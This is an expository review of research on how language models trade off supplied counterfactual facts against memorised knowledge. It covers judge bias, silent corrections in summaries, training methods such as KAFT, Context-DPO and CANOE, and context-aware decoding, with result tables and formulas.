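Llama 4 Scout also produced the clearest examples of memory overriding the input. When the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, it wrote the correct year, 1620. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because it was before his birth. The second case may not involve a remembered release date, since knowing roughly when Kryl lived is enough to rule out 1848.

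Kochelka and colleagues then repeated the run with an extra instruction to treat every triple as authoritative, even if it seemed false, and not to correct, hedge or refuse. The average score fell by only 0.012, and almost half of the texts were identical to the earlier ones. Llama 4 Scout's average fell by 0.188.

### The same texts with another judge

When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview rated the same texts, the gap between factual and counterfactual sets was 0.177 points, 3.6 times as large as with Kimi K3. The two judges also disagreed about the kind of error. In texts written from sets that large models had labelled counterfactual, DeepSeek found unsupported information 10.7% of the time and Kimi 0.7%. If DeepSeek had been the only judge, the study would have seemed to confirm that models resist facts they consider false.

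Kochelka and colleagues had good reason to prefer Kimi to DeepSeek as the judge. They rated 540 texts by hand and used those ratings to tune the judge's instructions, then rated another 108 texts as a fresh test. Kimi's chance-corrected agreement with the human ratings was 0.71 on both sets, while DeepSeek's fell from 0.56 on the first set to 0.35 on the second.

Even Kimi's ratings were biased towards factual sets. On the texts that people also rated, its scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points for factual sets but by only 0.16 for counterfactual ones. This difference of 0.19 is almost four times the gap the study set out to measure. The bias can't simply be subtracted from that gap, because the hand-rated sample deliberately included many poor texts, but it is large enough that it could explain the whole gap.

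When DeepSeek, as the judge, was told which facts were false, it scored texts from counterfactual sets about 0.25 points higher, but its scores agreed less with people's than before. A judge that is too harsh on text written from false facts can therefore become too lenient once it is told the facts are false.

### Silent corrections in summaries and answers

A model may behave differently when given a whole article and a looser instruction. In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a model replaces a false statement in its source with the true one. They call this "harmful factuality hallucination", where "hallucination" means content that the source does not support. In their example, a student's essay describes Confucius as a US philosopher of the Civil War period, and the model's summary makes him a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period.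 A teacher who read only the summary wouldn't know that the student had made a mistake.

Li and colleagues took 1,000 Wikipedia texts and changed the names in them by two methods. The first works on the vectors that BERT uses to represent words. If *v* is the vector of the original name, the method adds random noise *δ* and picks the word *w* in BERT's vocabulary whose vector is closest in direction:

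*ê* = argmax_*w* cos(*v* + *αδ*, Embed(*w*))

The number *α* sets the amount of noise. With a small *α*, "Einstein" might become "Bohr". The method always returns a single vocabulary item, so it can't replace a full name with another full name. In the second method, GPT-4o chose a substitute of the same type and similar length, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein.

The researchers then asked models to summarise or rephrase the changed texts. A program checked whether each output contained the substitute, the original, both or neither, and counted a silent correction if it found only the original. The table gives the results for summaries, where "ratio" is the memorisation ratio, calculated without outputs containing both names.

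| Model | Noise method: original | Noise method: substitute | Ratio | GPT-4o's choice: original | GPT-4o's choice: substitute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.65% | 10.01% | 43% | 3.54% | 20.78% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.88% | 10.57% | 36% | 2.53% | 17.47% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 5.35% | 10.66% | 33% | 2.11% | 18.71% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.81% | 11.42% | 20% | 1.51% | 17.06% | 8% |
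| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.78% | 17.95% | 21% | 1.86% | 25.29% | 7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.88% | 29.70% | 6% | 1.52% | 29.36% | 5% |

Silent corrections look rare because a summary leaves out most of the names in an article. When GPT-4o mentioned a name that the noise method had changed, and gave only one version of it, it used the original a third of the time. For names central to the article's theme, it gave the original in 20.5% of all cases and the substitute in 24.3%.

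Li and colleagues conclude that larger models correct more often. This holds within the Llama family and for GPT-4o against GPT-4o-mini, but o4-mini corrected more often than the larger reasoning model o1 (7.65% against 3.88% with the noise method). The kind of substitute mattered at least as much as the model. Most models corrected GPT-4o's well-matched substitutes far less often than the noise method's, probably because GPT-4o's fitted the text better. Adding more noise had almost no effect. Tripling *α* raised GPT-4.1's rate only from 5.88% to 6.25%, which could be chance.

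Some corrections may not have come from memory. According to the results of a check on names that appear several times in a text, only the first appearance was changed. If so, a model could have copied the original name from later in the text. Without the repeated names, GPT-4o's correction rate near the start of the texts fell from 4.39% to 1.67%. Much of that fall occurred because summaries mention names that appear only once less often, but the memorisation ratio also fell, from about 12% to 8%.

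Models returned to the original fact much more often when answering questions than when writing summaries. Li and colleagues kept only questions that a model had answered correctly from the unchanged text, then gave it the original and the substitute as the two options. With GPT-4o's substitutes, GPT-4.1 chose the original 36% of the time, but its correction rate in summaries was 2.5%. When summarising, a model can leave out a doubtful name, which the two-option questions didn't allow.

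To find out how corrections arise, the researchers read outputs that contained both names and identified three mechanisms:

- **Error correction.** The model contrasts the two names. Given a text that calls Kilimanjaro the world's highest mountain, it writes that Everest, not Kilimanjaro, is the highest.
- **Coreference and homonym mixing.** The model confuses which names belong to the same thing, for example by treating IBM and International Business Machines as two companies.
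- **Conflation and fabrication.** The model merges separate people or events, so that two actors from unrelated sentences end up starring in the same film.

These mechanisms explain the silent corrections less well, since by definition those outputs contain only one name. The first example isn't silent, because the output states what the model has changed. GPT-4.1 also rated how strongly each mechanism was present, including in its own outputs.

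Finally, Li and colleagues told the models to use only the given text, not their own knowledge. With the noise method, this roughly halved the correction rates of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. GPT-4.1's rate fell from over 5% to under 2.5%.

### Why both results can hold

Kochelka and colleagues found almost no effect of false facts, while Li and colleagues found that some models restored the original name in a third of the cases where the models gave just one version. The difference in instructions probably explains much of this. "Summarize the given text" leaves open whether to keep the errors, and a person might fix an obvious one. The triple prompt required models to preserve every value. This would also explain why an extra instruction halved the corrections in summaries but had no effect on the triples, where the prompt was already strict.

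The changed facts also differed. An article about Confucius still contains many clues to who he was after a program changes his nationality. A set of triples contains few such clues, and Kochelka and colleagues often replaced the subject as well as the object, so there might be no original fact left to recognise. Their subjects were also more obscure. Llama 4 Scout did correct a changed fact about the Battle of White Mountain, but that is one of the better-known events in Czech history.

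The scores also measure different things. Li and colleagues counted one type of error, while Kochelka and colleagues averaged a general rating in which one wrong entity usually lowers the score by one point. If a model restored the original in 2% of texts, the average would fall by about 0.02, which is the gap in Kimi's results for large models. The two sets of results are therefore closer than they first appear. The studies also used different models, and neither ran the other's task on its own models, so the results don't show how much each factor contributed.

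In the changed-fact test, the SURGE dialogues fall somewhere between these two cases. The model receives a bare triple with few clues to the original, as in the Czech and Slovak study, but it writes a free reply and can leave the fact out, as in a summary. The premise that models treat false facts like true ones is well supported for strict transcription of triples, but much less so for open conversation about famous subjects.

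### When following a false fact is right

The studies so far count every correction as an error. Whether it is one depends on what the user wants to know.

A model asked to summarise a novel in which the Axis powers won the Second World War should follow the text, because the user wants to know what happens in the book. A summary in which the Allies won would be wrong about the novel, and most readers would not need a note that the events are not real.

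A model should also follow a corrected company record, but for a different reason: its memory is out of date. Suppose the record names Priya Shah as chief executive, while older web pages name her predecessor, Martin Cole. If the model changes the name back to Cole, it undoes a correction that somebody has just made. A short note about the older sources might help a user who has seen Cole's name, but if the model added one to every updated record, users would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

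A medical question is harder. Suppose a typo in a leaflet gives the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for adults as 40 grams instead of the usual 4. Repeating that figure would be dangerous. Silently correcting it would give the user the right dose here, but the error would stay in the leaflet for the next reader. And if the model's memory were wrong, the user would have no sign that the answer didn't come from the leaflet. It is safer for the model to give both figures and say that the leaflet appears to be wrong.

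In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) built a dataset that pairs questions about which treatment works better with counterfactual evidence from clinical trials. They note that following the evidence is generally desirable in medicine, but ask what a model should do if the evidence conflicts with its prior knowledge or with safety rules.

Declining makes sense if the model can't answer responsibly, for instance because the leaflet's dose is unreadable and the model doesn't know the drug. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues count such abstention as part of faithfulness. But declining to use the company record would defeat the purpose of supplying it.

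*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) includes three of these situations in one benchmark. As *aiXamine* (2025) describes it, the benchmark has 4,992 questions with accompanying texts. If the text lacks the answer, the model should say that the answer is unknown. If documents disagree, it should report the conflict. If the text contradicts common sense, as with a moon made of marshmallows, it should follow the text. *FaithEval* found that even the strongest models tested often failed to stay faithful to the text, and that larger models weren't necessarily better. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that models had particular trouble with the counterfactual texts, often answering from common knowledge instead.

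*FaithEval* requires a model to report a conflict between two documents, but not one between a document and facts the model has memorised. This is reasonable for a reading test, because the question is about the text, but it would be a poor rule for the leaflet, where the user needs to know about the conflict whichever source is right.

Published guidelines for models are broader. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells models to obey users and developers except in certain categories that require a refusal or a safe alternative. The spec's measures for limiting harm from mistakes include avoiding factual errors, expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make their own decisions. These principles support following the text as instructed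 in the case of the novel, but for the leaflet they favour an answer that mentions the discrepancy, which would score lower on a strict changed-fact test.

### How Knowledge F1 scores the four responses

The next table gives a possible response of each kind for the three tasks, with its KF1 in brackets. The response in the first row repeats the supplied fact word for word, and the calculation ignores "a" and "the".

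| Response | Novel | Medical leaflet | Company record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | The Axis powers won the war (1.00) | The maximum daily dose is 40 grams (1.00) | The chief executive is Priya Shah (1.00) |
| Correct silently | The Allied powers won the war (0.75) | The maximum daily dose is 4 grams (0.83) | The chief executive is Martin Cole (0.60) |
| Mention the conflict | The Axis powers won the war, which is not what really happened (0.57) | The leaflet gives 40 grams, but the maximum daily dose is 4 grams (0.71) | The chief executive is Priya Shah, though older sources name Martin Cole (0.63) |
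| Decline | I can't repeat false claims about history (0) | Please check this with a pharmacist (0) | I can't verify who runs the company (0) |

Following the supplied fact gets the top KF1 score in every column. That is right for the novel and the company record, but for the leaflet it rewards the most dangerous answer. The best answer to the medical question scores 0.71, less than the silent correction, because its explanation adds words that are not in the supplied fact. A model that learned to warn users about errors would therefore score lower on KF1, even than one that changed the facts without telling them.

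Other scores treat the same answer differently. In *HalluLens*, a response to a *FaithEval* question counts as correct if it contains the expected answer. The warning about the leaflet would pass because it contains "40 grams", even though the figure is presented as wrong. Li and colleagues' program would group it with answers that give both versions, separate from silent corrections. A judge who sorted answers by what they assert would count it as the original answer, and so as a failure to follow the input.

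A model can therefore score low on changed facts because it read them, detected the error and reported it. T5-small was unlikely to do this, but current chat models often can, so the problem grows as models improve. Researchers who sort replies by the claims they contain would need an additional group for replies that mention the conflict.

Testers can also design the test so that following the supplied facts is clearly right. They could tell the model that the user wants to know what the source contains, or present the facts as part of a story. They could also use changes that could really have happened since the model's training, such as a new chief executive or a new world champion. Like the claim that Jane Austen wrote Moby Dick, these changes contradict the model's memory, but the model has no good reason to reject them, and they are much closer to the facts that people supply in practice.

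## What training and decoding do to the result

Kang and colleagues used changed facts to test SURGE's contrastive loss, a training method. Other researchers have trained models directly on changed facts, or altered decoding, the step that picks words from the model's probabilities. Both approaches can greatly raise a changed-fact score, but a higher score doesn't always mean the model uses its input better.

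### Training on false passages

Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, developed knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT). They wanted a model to follow a passage that answers the question, even if the answer is false, and to ignore a passage that doesn't. Let *M* be the original model, *M*′ the model after training, *q* the question and *c* the passage. The training targets are

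*M*′(*c*, *q*) = *a*, if *c* answers *q*

*M*′(*c*, *q*) = *M*(*q*), if it does not

Here *a* is the answer in the passage, and *M*(*q*) is the original model's answer without a passage. Each target also names the source. If a passage said Jane Austen wrote Moby Dick, the target would be "Jane Austen (from context)". If the passage was irrelevant and the original model had answered Herman Melville, the target would be "Herman Melville (irrelevant context)". A T5 model generated the false answers, and a program replaced the true answers with them.

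Li and colleagues used test questions that all five of their original models had answered correctly without a passage, so every model had a memorised answer that could conflict with the passage. The largest, PaLM 540B, did 24 times better on false passages after KAFT than after ordinary fine-tuning, which trained it to give the true answer even when the passage didn't contain it.

Some of this improvement doesn't require false passages. After ordinary fine-tuning, PaLM 62B gave the substitute for 15% of the test questions. A version of KAFT without changed facts raised this to 33%. Leaving out TriviaQA's training questions, whose retrieved passages often failed to support the answer, raised it to 52%. The fine-tuning data contained no substitutes for these models to learn to copy. They probably relied more on passages because training no longer rewarded them for answering without using one.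 This fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that training on gold passages reduced reliance on memory.

PaLM 540B also memorised few of the invented answers in the false passages. When Li and colleagues asked it the training questions without a passage, it gave the invented answer 0.7% of the time after KAFT, compared with 0.6% before.

Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, trained T5 models to give two answers at once, one from the passage and one from memory. They used four kinds of training example, shown here for the question of who wrote Moby Dick:

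| Passage | Answer from the passage | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Herman Melville | Herman Melville |
| Changed | Jane Austen | Herman Melville |
| Empty | Unanswerable | Herman Melville |
| Taken from another question | Unanswerable | Herman Melville |

With this training, the 11-billion-parameter model gave the substitute for 84.9% of changed passages, compared with 66.8% for a model trained only on original passages. The first model was less accurate on original passages, at 78.1%, which is suspicious because the two sets of passages differ only in the swapped entity. Neeman and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised the changed text as unnatural. If so, it would have been able to find the answer by picking out the name that didn't fit.

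Answers from memory were also correct more often with a changed passage (44.7% of questions) than with an empty one (31.1%), probably because the rest of the passage contained hints. For example, a passage changed to make Freddie Highmore the first person on the Moon still describes a lunar mission. Much of this "memory" came from fine-tuning. On questions whose answers did not occur in the training data, accuracy with a changed passage fell to 12.7%.

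Training on changed passages may not carry over fully to new questions. Zhang and colleagues added small modules to GPT-2 and trained them on changed passages. The model then gave the substitute answer for 90.8% of the training questions from Natural Questions, but for only about 64% of the test questions.

### A dataset of 99,094 changed passages

In April 2026, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, released a much larger training set. They started from SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and TriviaQA, and changed the passages automatically:

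1. A program that recognises names, dates and numbers collected 76,953 of them from the SQuAD passages and sorted them into eight types, such as person and organisation.
2. For each question, the program looked for the answer among the entities it recognised in the passage. It discarded the question if it found no match.
3. It drew a random entity of the same type, trying up to five times to find one between 0.3 and 3 times as long as the original, and replaced every occurrence of the original.
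4. It kept the example only if the substitute appeared in the new passage but not in the old one, the passage had changed and had at least 50 characters, the original had occurred no more than ten times, and the substitute had at least two characters.

Of 174,640 questions, 99,094 remained, about half from each source. The training set contains 79,275 of these. Nearly two thirds of the discarded questions failed because the program found no matching entity, often because the answer was a description or a common noun. The dataset therefore provides little evidence about other kinds of false facts.

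Ju and colleagues report that 200 randomly chosen examples passed all of their automatic checks, but these examples came only from SQuAD. The checks tested things such as whether the substitute was present and the original gone, not whether the text made sense. In one TriviaQA passage, the singer David Soul is born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and the same replacement produced the "Amritsar White Sox".

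Another printed example lists "Sri Lanka" as the correct answer to a question about the rufiyaa, but the excerpt from the changed passage still calls the rufiyaa the currency of the Maldives. This may be a misprint, but if it isn't, the example would train a model to contradict its passage. None of the six conditions for keeping an example requires the original answer to be absent from the changed passage.

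Ju and colleagues didn't train a model on the dataset, so the effect of training on it is unknown. Because the substitute is the right answer to every changed passage, a model could learn the shortcut of picking whichever entity fits the text worst. Mixing in the original passages, which the dataset also includes, would make this shortcut less reliable.

### Training by preference and reward

Instead of giving a model only the answer to imitate, researchers can train it to prefer one answer over another. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) replaced tails in Wikidata triples and wrote two answers to each question. The faithful answer *y*₊ follows the changed passage, and the stubborn answer *y*₋ gives the true fact. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

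*L* = −log σ( β log [π(*y*₊ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₊ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*₋ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₋ | *x*)] )

Here *x* is the passage with the question, π gives the probabilities of the model being trained, π₀ gives those of the original model, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The number β controls how far the model may move from the original. The two models are identical at the start, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β = 1 and training doubles the probability of "Jane Austen" and halves that of "Herman Melville", the loss falls to about 0.22.

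Bi and colleagues tested the models on ConFiQA, the benchmark that also supplied the training pairs. The table gives the share of single-step questions each model answered with the substitute, with the memorisation ratio in brackets. The middle column shows the effect of a prompt that presents the passage as somebody's opinion and tells the model to answer from it.

| Model | Original | Stronger prompt | Context-DPO |
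|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 61.5% (29.4%) | 77.3% (14.7%) | 92.3% (3.5%) |
| Llama3-8B | 35.8% (55.3%) | 32.7% (48.2%) | 69.7% (15.4%) |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3% (50.8%) | 60.3% (24.3%) | 78.6% (12.3%) |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0% (65.4%) | 58.0% (26.0%) | 74.3% (13.5%) |

Context-DPO had the best result for every model, but for Qwen2-7B the prompt alone produced about two thirds of the gain. Instructions also reduced silent corrections in summaries, so an untrained model's low score may partly reflect an unclear request. Fine-tuning on the faithful answers alone had almost no effect, raising Qwen2-7B to 24.8%. When given no passage, the models trained with Context-DPO did about as well as before on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the largest drop on any of its three measures was about two points.

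Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, used a reinforcement learning method called CANOE. GPT-4o turned Wikidata triples into 10,000 questions with passages, some containing the true tail and others a substitute. The model being trained writes a group of answers to each question, and training raises the probability of those whose reward is above the group's average.

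Each answer has a long and a short version, and can earn three rewards. One is for using the required layout, and another is for a short version that exactly matches the tail entity. For the third, the program replaces the passage with the long version and checks whether the model can still find the right short answer. This check ensures that the long version contains the fact, but it doesn't penalise unsupported details.

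Si and colleagues also replaced the changed-fact examples with the same number of true ones. Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on tasks with short answers was 51.9% before training, 67.8% after training on true facts only, and 73.1% with changed facts included. Training on true facts alone therefore produced about three quarters of the improvement, much as with KAFT.

The two studies also show how much the scoring and the prompt matter. Bi and colleagues report 35.8% for the original Llama3-8B on the single-step questions in ConFiQA. Si and colleagues report 69.7% for the same model, the same figure Bi and colleagues measured after Context-DPO. Si and colleagues accepted any reply that contained the substitute, while Bi and colleagues' earlier study excluded replies that rejected the substitute or also gave the original. The prompts also differed, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole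 gap.

### Whether models learn to copy names that don't fit

When Si and colleagues rewarded only short answers, the model started to copy pieces of the passage even when the task was to write a summary or a full explanation. GPT-4o's rating of its long answers fell from 64.3 to 23.5, compared with 79.7 for the full method. They gave no faithfulness score for this model because the copying made the score meaningless, and KF1 has the same problem because it also rewards copying.

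A model could also learn a narrower habit, such as picking the most surprising name in the passage. Tests that resemble the training data can't detect this, because the surprising name is always the answer in them. Si and colleagues ran several other kinds of test that can detect it. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3-8B after different kinds of training. "Fine-tuning" means imitating the correct answers in CANOE's training data. The ConFiQA results include questions that need several steps.

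| Training | ConFiQA, false passages | ConFiQA, true passages | FaithEval, false passages | Retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 59.3 | 52.0 | 44.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 70.3 | 59.9 | 43.0 | 21.0 |
| Context-DPO | 72.9 | 59.5 | 37.5 | 43.8 |
| CANOE | 80.9 | 84.9 | 74.6 | 51.7 |

Context-DPO always rewards the answer that contradicts the true fact, so a model might learn to avoid whatever it remembers. Accuracy on true passages hardly changed, which is evidence against this. The FaithEval results are more concerning. FaithEval's false passages support one of several options in a multiple-choice question, and the answer is often not a name. Fine-tuning and Context-DPO both improved results on swapped names but made them worse on FaithEval. This is consistent with the models having learned something specific to swapped names, but the answer format could also explain it, since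 Context-DPO trains a model to end with a set phrase and the FaithEval score depends on matching keywords.

Retrieved passages are often irrelevant and may not contain the answer. Fine-tuning more than halved accuracy on them, perhaps because the model had learned to take an answer from any passage it received. CANOE used the same training examples without this loss, so the examples alone can't be the cause.

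The multi-step questions in ConFiQA better test whether a model is just copying from the passage. In one set, only one step of the chain is false. If the passage says the footballer Bobby Moore was American and the question asks for his country's head of state, the answer is the American president, and a model that copies "United States" gets it wrong. The questions are split evenly between two, three and four steps, so if the false step is equally likely to be any of them, the substituted entity is the answer to only about 36% of the questions. CANOE raised Llama-3-8B's exact-match score on this set from 47.9% to 73.5%, so the model must often have used the false fact instead of just repeating it.

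A more direct test would put an out-of-place name where it has no bearing on the question. For example, a passage could correctly credit *Moby Dick* to Melville but name Jane Austen as the captain of the whaling ship on which he sailed. Asked who wrote the book, a model that copies surprising names would answer Austen. The main experiments on KAFT, DisentQA, Context-DPO and CANOE include no such passage. Li and colleagues did test KAFT on passages that share the question's topic but lack the answer, though none contained swapped names. After KAFT, PaLM 540B was six times as good at not taking an answer from these passages as it was after ordinary fine-tuning. Fully fictitious documents like those in *MemoReason* would also help, because no single name stands out when all are unfamiliar.

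### Context-aware decoding

Researchers can also raise the score without any training. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding (CAD), which favours words that the supplied text has made more likely. Let *c* be the text, *x* the question and *y* a possible next word. For each word, CAD takes the ratio that PMI-Faith uses for whole replies and multiplies the ordinary probability by a power of it:

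*p*′(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y* | *c*, *x*) · [*p*(*y* | *c*, *x*) / *p*(*y* | *x*)]^α

The sign ∝ means that the program then divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

log *p*′(*y*) = (1 + α) log *p*(*y* | *c*, *x*) − α log *p*(*y* | *x*) + constant

The program runs the model twice for each word, once with the supplied text and once without, and combines the results. With α = 0 this is ordinary decoding, and a larger α gives the text more influence.

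Suppose a model's vocabulary contains only "Melville" and "Austen", and α = 1. The supplied triple credits Moby Dick to Austen.

| | Melville | Austen |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the triple | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Probability with the triple | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Combined value | 0.60²/0.95 = 0.38 | 0.40²/0.05 = 3.20 |
| Probability under CAD | 0.11 | 0.89 |

Under ordinary decoding, Melville would still be the more likely answer. But the triple has made Austen eight times as likely, and CAD amplifies this increase enough to change the answer to Austen.

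An irrelevant text can have the same effect. Suppose the question is still about Moby Dick, but the triple is (Emma, written by, Jane Austen). Mentioning Austen raises her probability from 0.05 to 0.30 and lowers Melville's from 0.95 to 0.70, so Melville is still the more likely answer. CAD gives Austen 0.30²/0.05 = 1.80 and Melville 0.70²/0.95 = 0.52. After normalisation, Austen's probability is 0.78, and the model gives a wrong answer that the triple doesn't support. Shi and colleagues note that CAD does nothing if the text leaves the probabilities unchanged, but even an irrelevant text can change them. If a relevant text is wrong, as with the faulty dose in the medical leaflet, CAD makes the model more likely to repeat the error.

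On NQ-Swap, CAD raised LLaMA-30B's rate of exact matches with the substitute answer from 9.6% to 37.7%. With unchanged passages, the model's share of correct answers also rose, from 23.8% to 34.0%, so CAD did more than override memory. The larger FLAN-T5 model, which had been trained on Natural Questions, gained less on changed passages (73.0% to 77.1%) and lost accuracy on unchanged ones (85.5% to 82.5%).

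Lee and colleagues compared CAD with later methods in *Two Views, Two Strengths*. The table shows the change in score from ordinary sampling, in points, averaged over six models. The false passages come from NQ-Swap and FaithEval, and the true ones from three sets of ordinary questions. The last column is a check on ConFiQA, which was not used to choose the settings.

| Method | False passages | True passages | ConFiQA |
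|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | +7.8 | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| AdaCAD | +3.2 | +0.1 | +2.5 |
| Random-passage decoding | +5.8 | −0.3 | +4.6 |
| Instructive decoding | +5.8 | 0.0 | +6.3 |
| Factorised decoding | +7.2 | +0.8 | +7.1 |

CAD had the largest gain on false passages but was the only method with a sizeable loss on true ones. It turned 7.1% of ordinary sampling's correct answers on true passages into wrong ones. Doubling the chosen strength increased the loss on true passages from 2.1 to 7.7 points. A test that used only changed facts would not measure this loss and would rank CAD first.

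AdaCAD, from 2025, makes the same comparison as CAD but adjusts its strength according to how much the two sets of probabilities differ. Random-passage decoding compares the full prompt with one that contains an unrelated passage. Instructive decoding compares it with one that keeps the passage but tells the model to ignore it and use its own knowledge. Lee and colleagues propose factorised decoding, which makes both of these comparisons and gives the instruction-based one twice the weight. They found that reversing the instruction mattered mainly when the passage contradicted the model's memory, so the instruction-based comparison can be strong without doing much harm to answers from true passages.

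The same six models, with unchanged weights, averaged 56.9 on NQ-Swap with ordinary sampling and 64.9 with factorised decoding. A changed-fact score therefore depends on the decoding method as well as the model.

### When methods for factuality reduce the use of supplied facts

Some methods instead aim to make models state more accurately what they have learned. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead author as *Context-DPO*, tested how such methods affect models' use of supplied facts.

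DoLa compares predictions from different layers of a model, and ICD compares the model with a version that researchers have induced to state falsehoods. ITI and TruthX instead shift the model's activations in a direction associated with true statements.

The test used multi-step questions from the MQuAKE dataset, with false facts in the prompt. One question is what the official language is in the country where the spouse of the creator of *WWE Velocity* is a citizen. The prompt contains the statements that Stan Lee created the programme and that the official language of the US is German. As in ConFiQA's multi-step questions, the model has to combine supplied facts with remembered ones. Here it has to remember that Lee's wife, Joan Lee, is a US citizen to reach the expected answer, German. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B with three worked examples in the prompt, next to its accuracy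 at picking the one true answer on TruthfulQA.

| Method | TruthfulQA | Questions with supplied false facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 68.5% |
| DoLa | 32.9% | 52.3% |
| ICD | 46.3% | 50.1% |
| ITI | 37.0% | 51.9% |
| TruthX | 54.2% | 26.7% |

TruthX produced both the largest improvement on TruthfulQA and the largest reduction in the use of supplied facts. With ten worked examples, the unmodified model scored 81.3% and the model with TruthX scored 32.7%. Every method that Bi and colleagues tried on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 also lowered its score, from 78.3% to between 55.2% and 64.3% with three examples.

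Bi and colleagues attribute the losses to overconfidence in memory, citing their finding that the methods made words from the supplied fact less likely and words from the remembered one more likely. But Llama-2-7B lost almost 17 points with ITI, which didn't improve this TruthfulQA score, and DoLa lowered it, so greater factuality can't be the whole explanation. The methods may also have damaged the models' ability to reason through several steps. Repeating the test with true facts in the prompt would show how much of the loss comes from conflict with memory.

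The scoring may also account for some of the loss. Bi and colleagues list failure to follow the format of the worked examples as a form of unfaithfulness. In their example, the model uses the supplied fact, answering that the official language is German according to the context, but then adds that this is incorrect and that the language is English.
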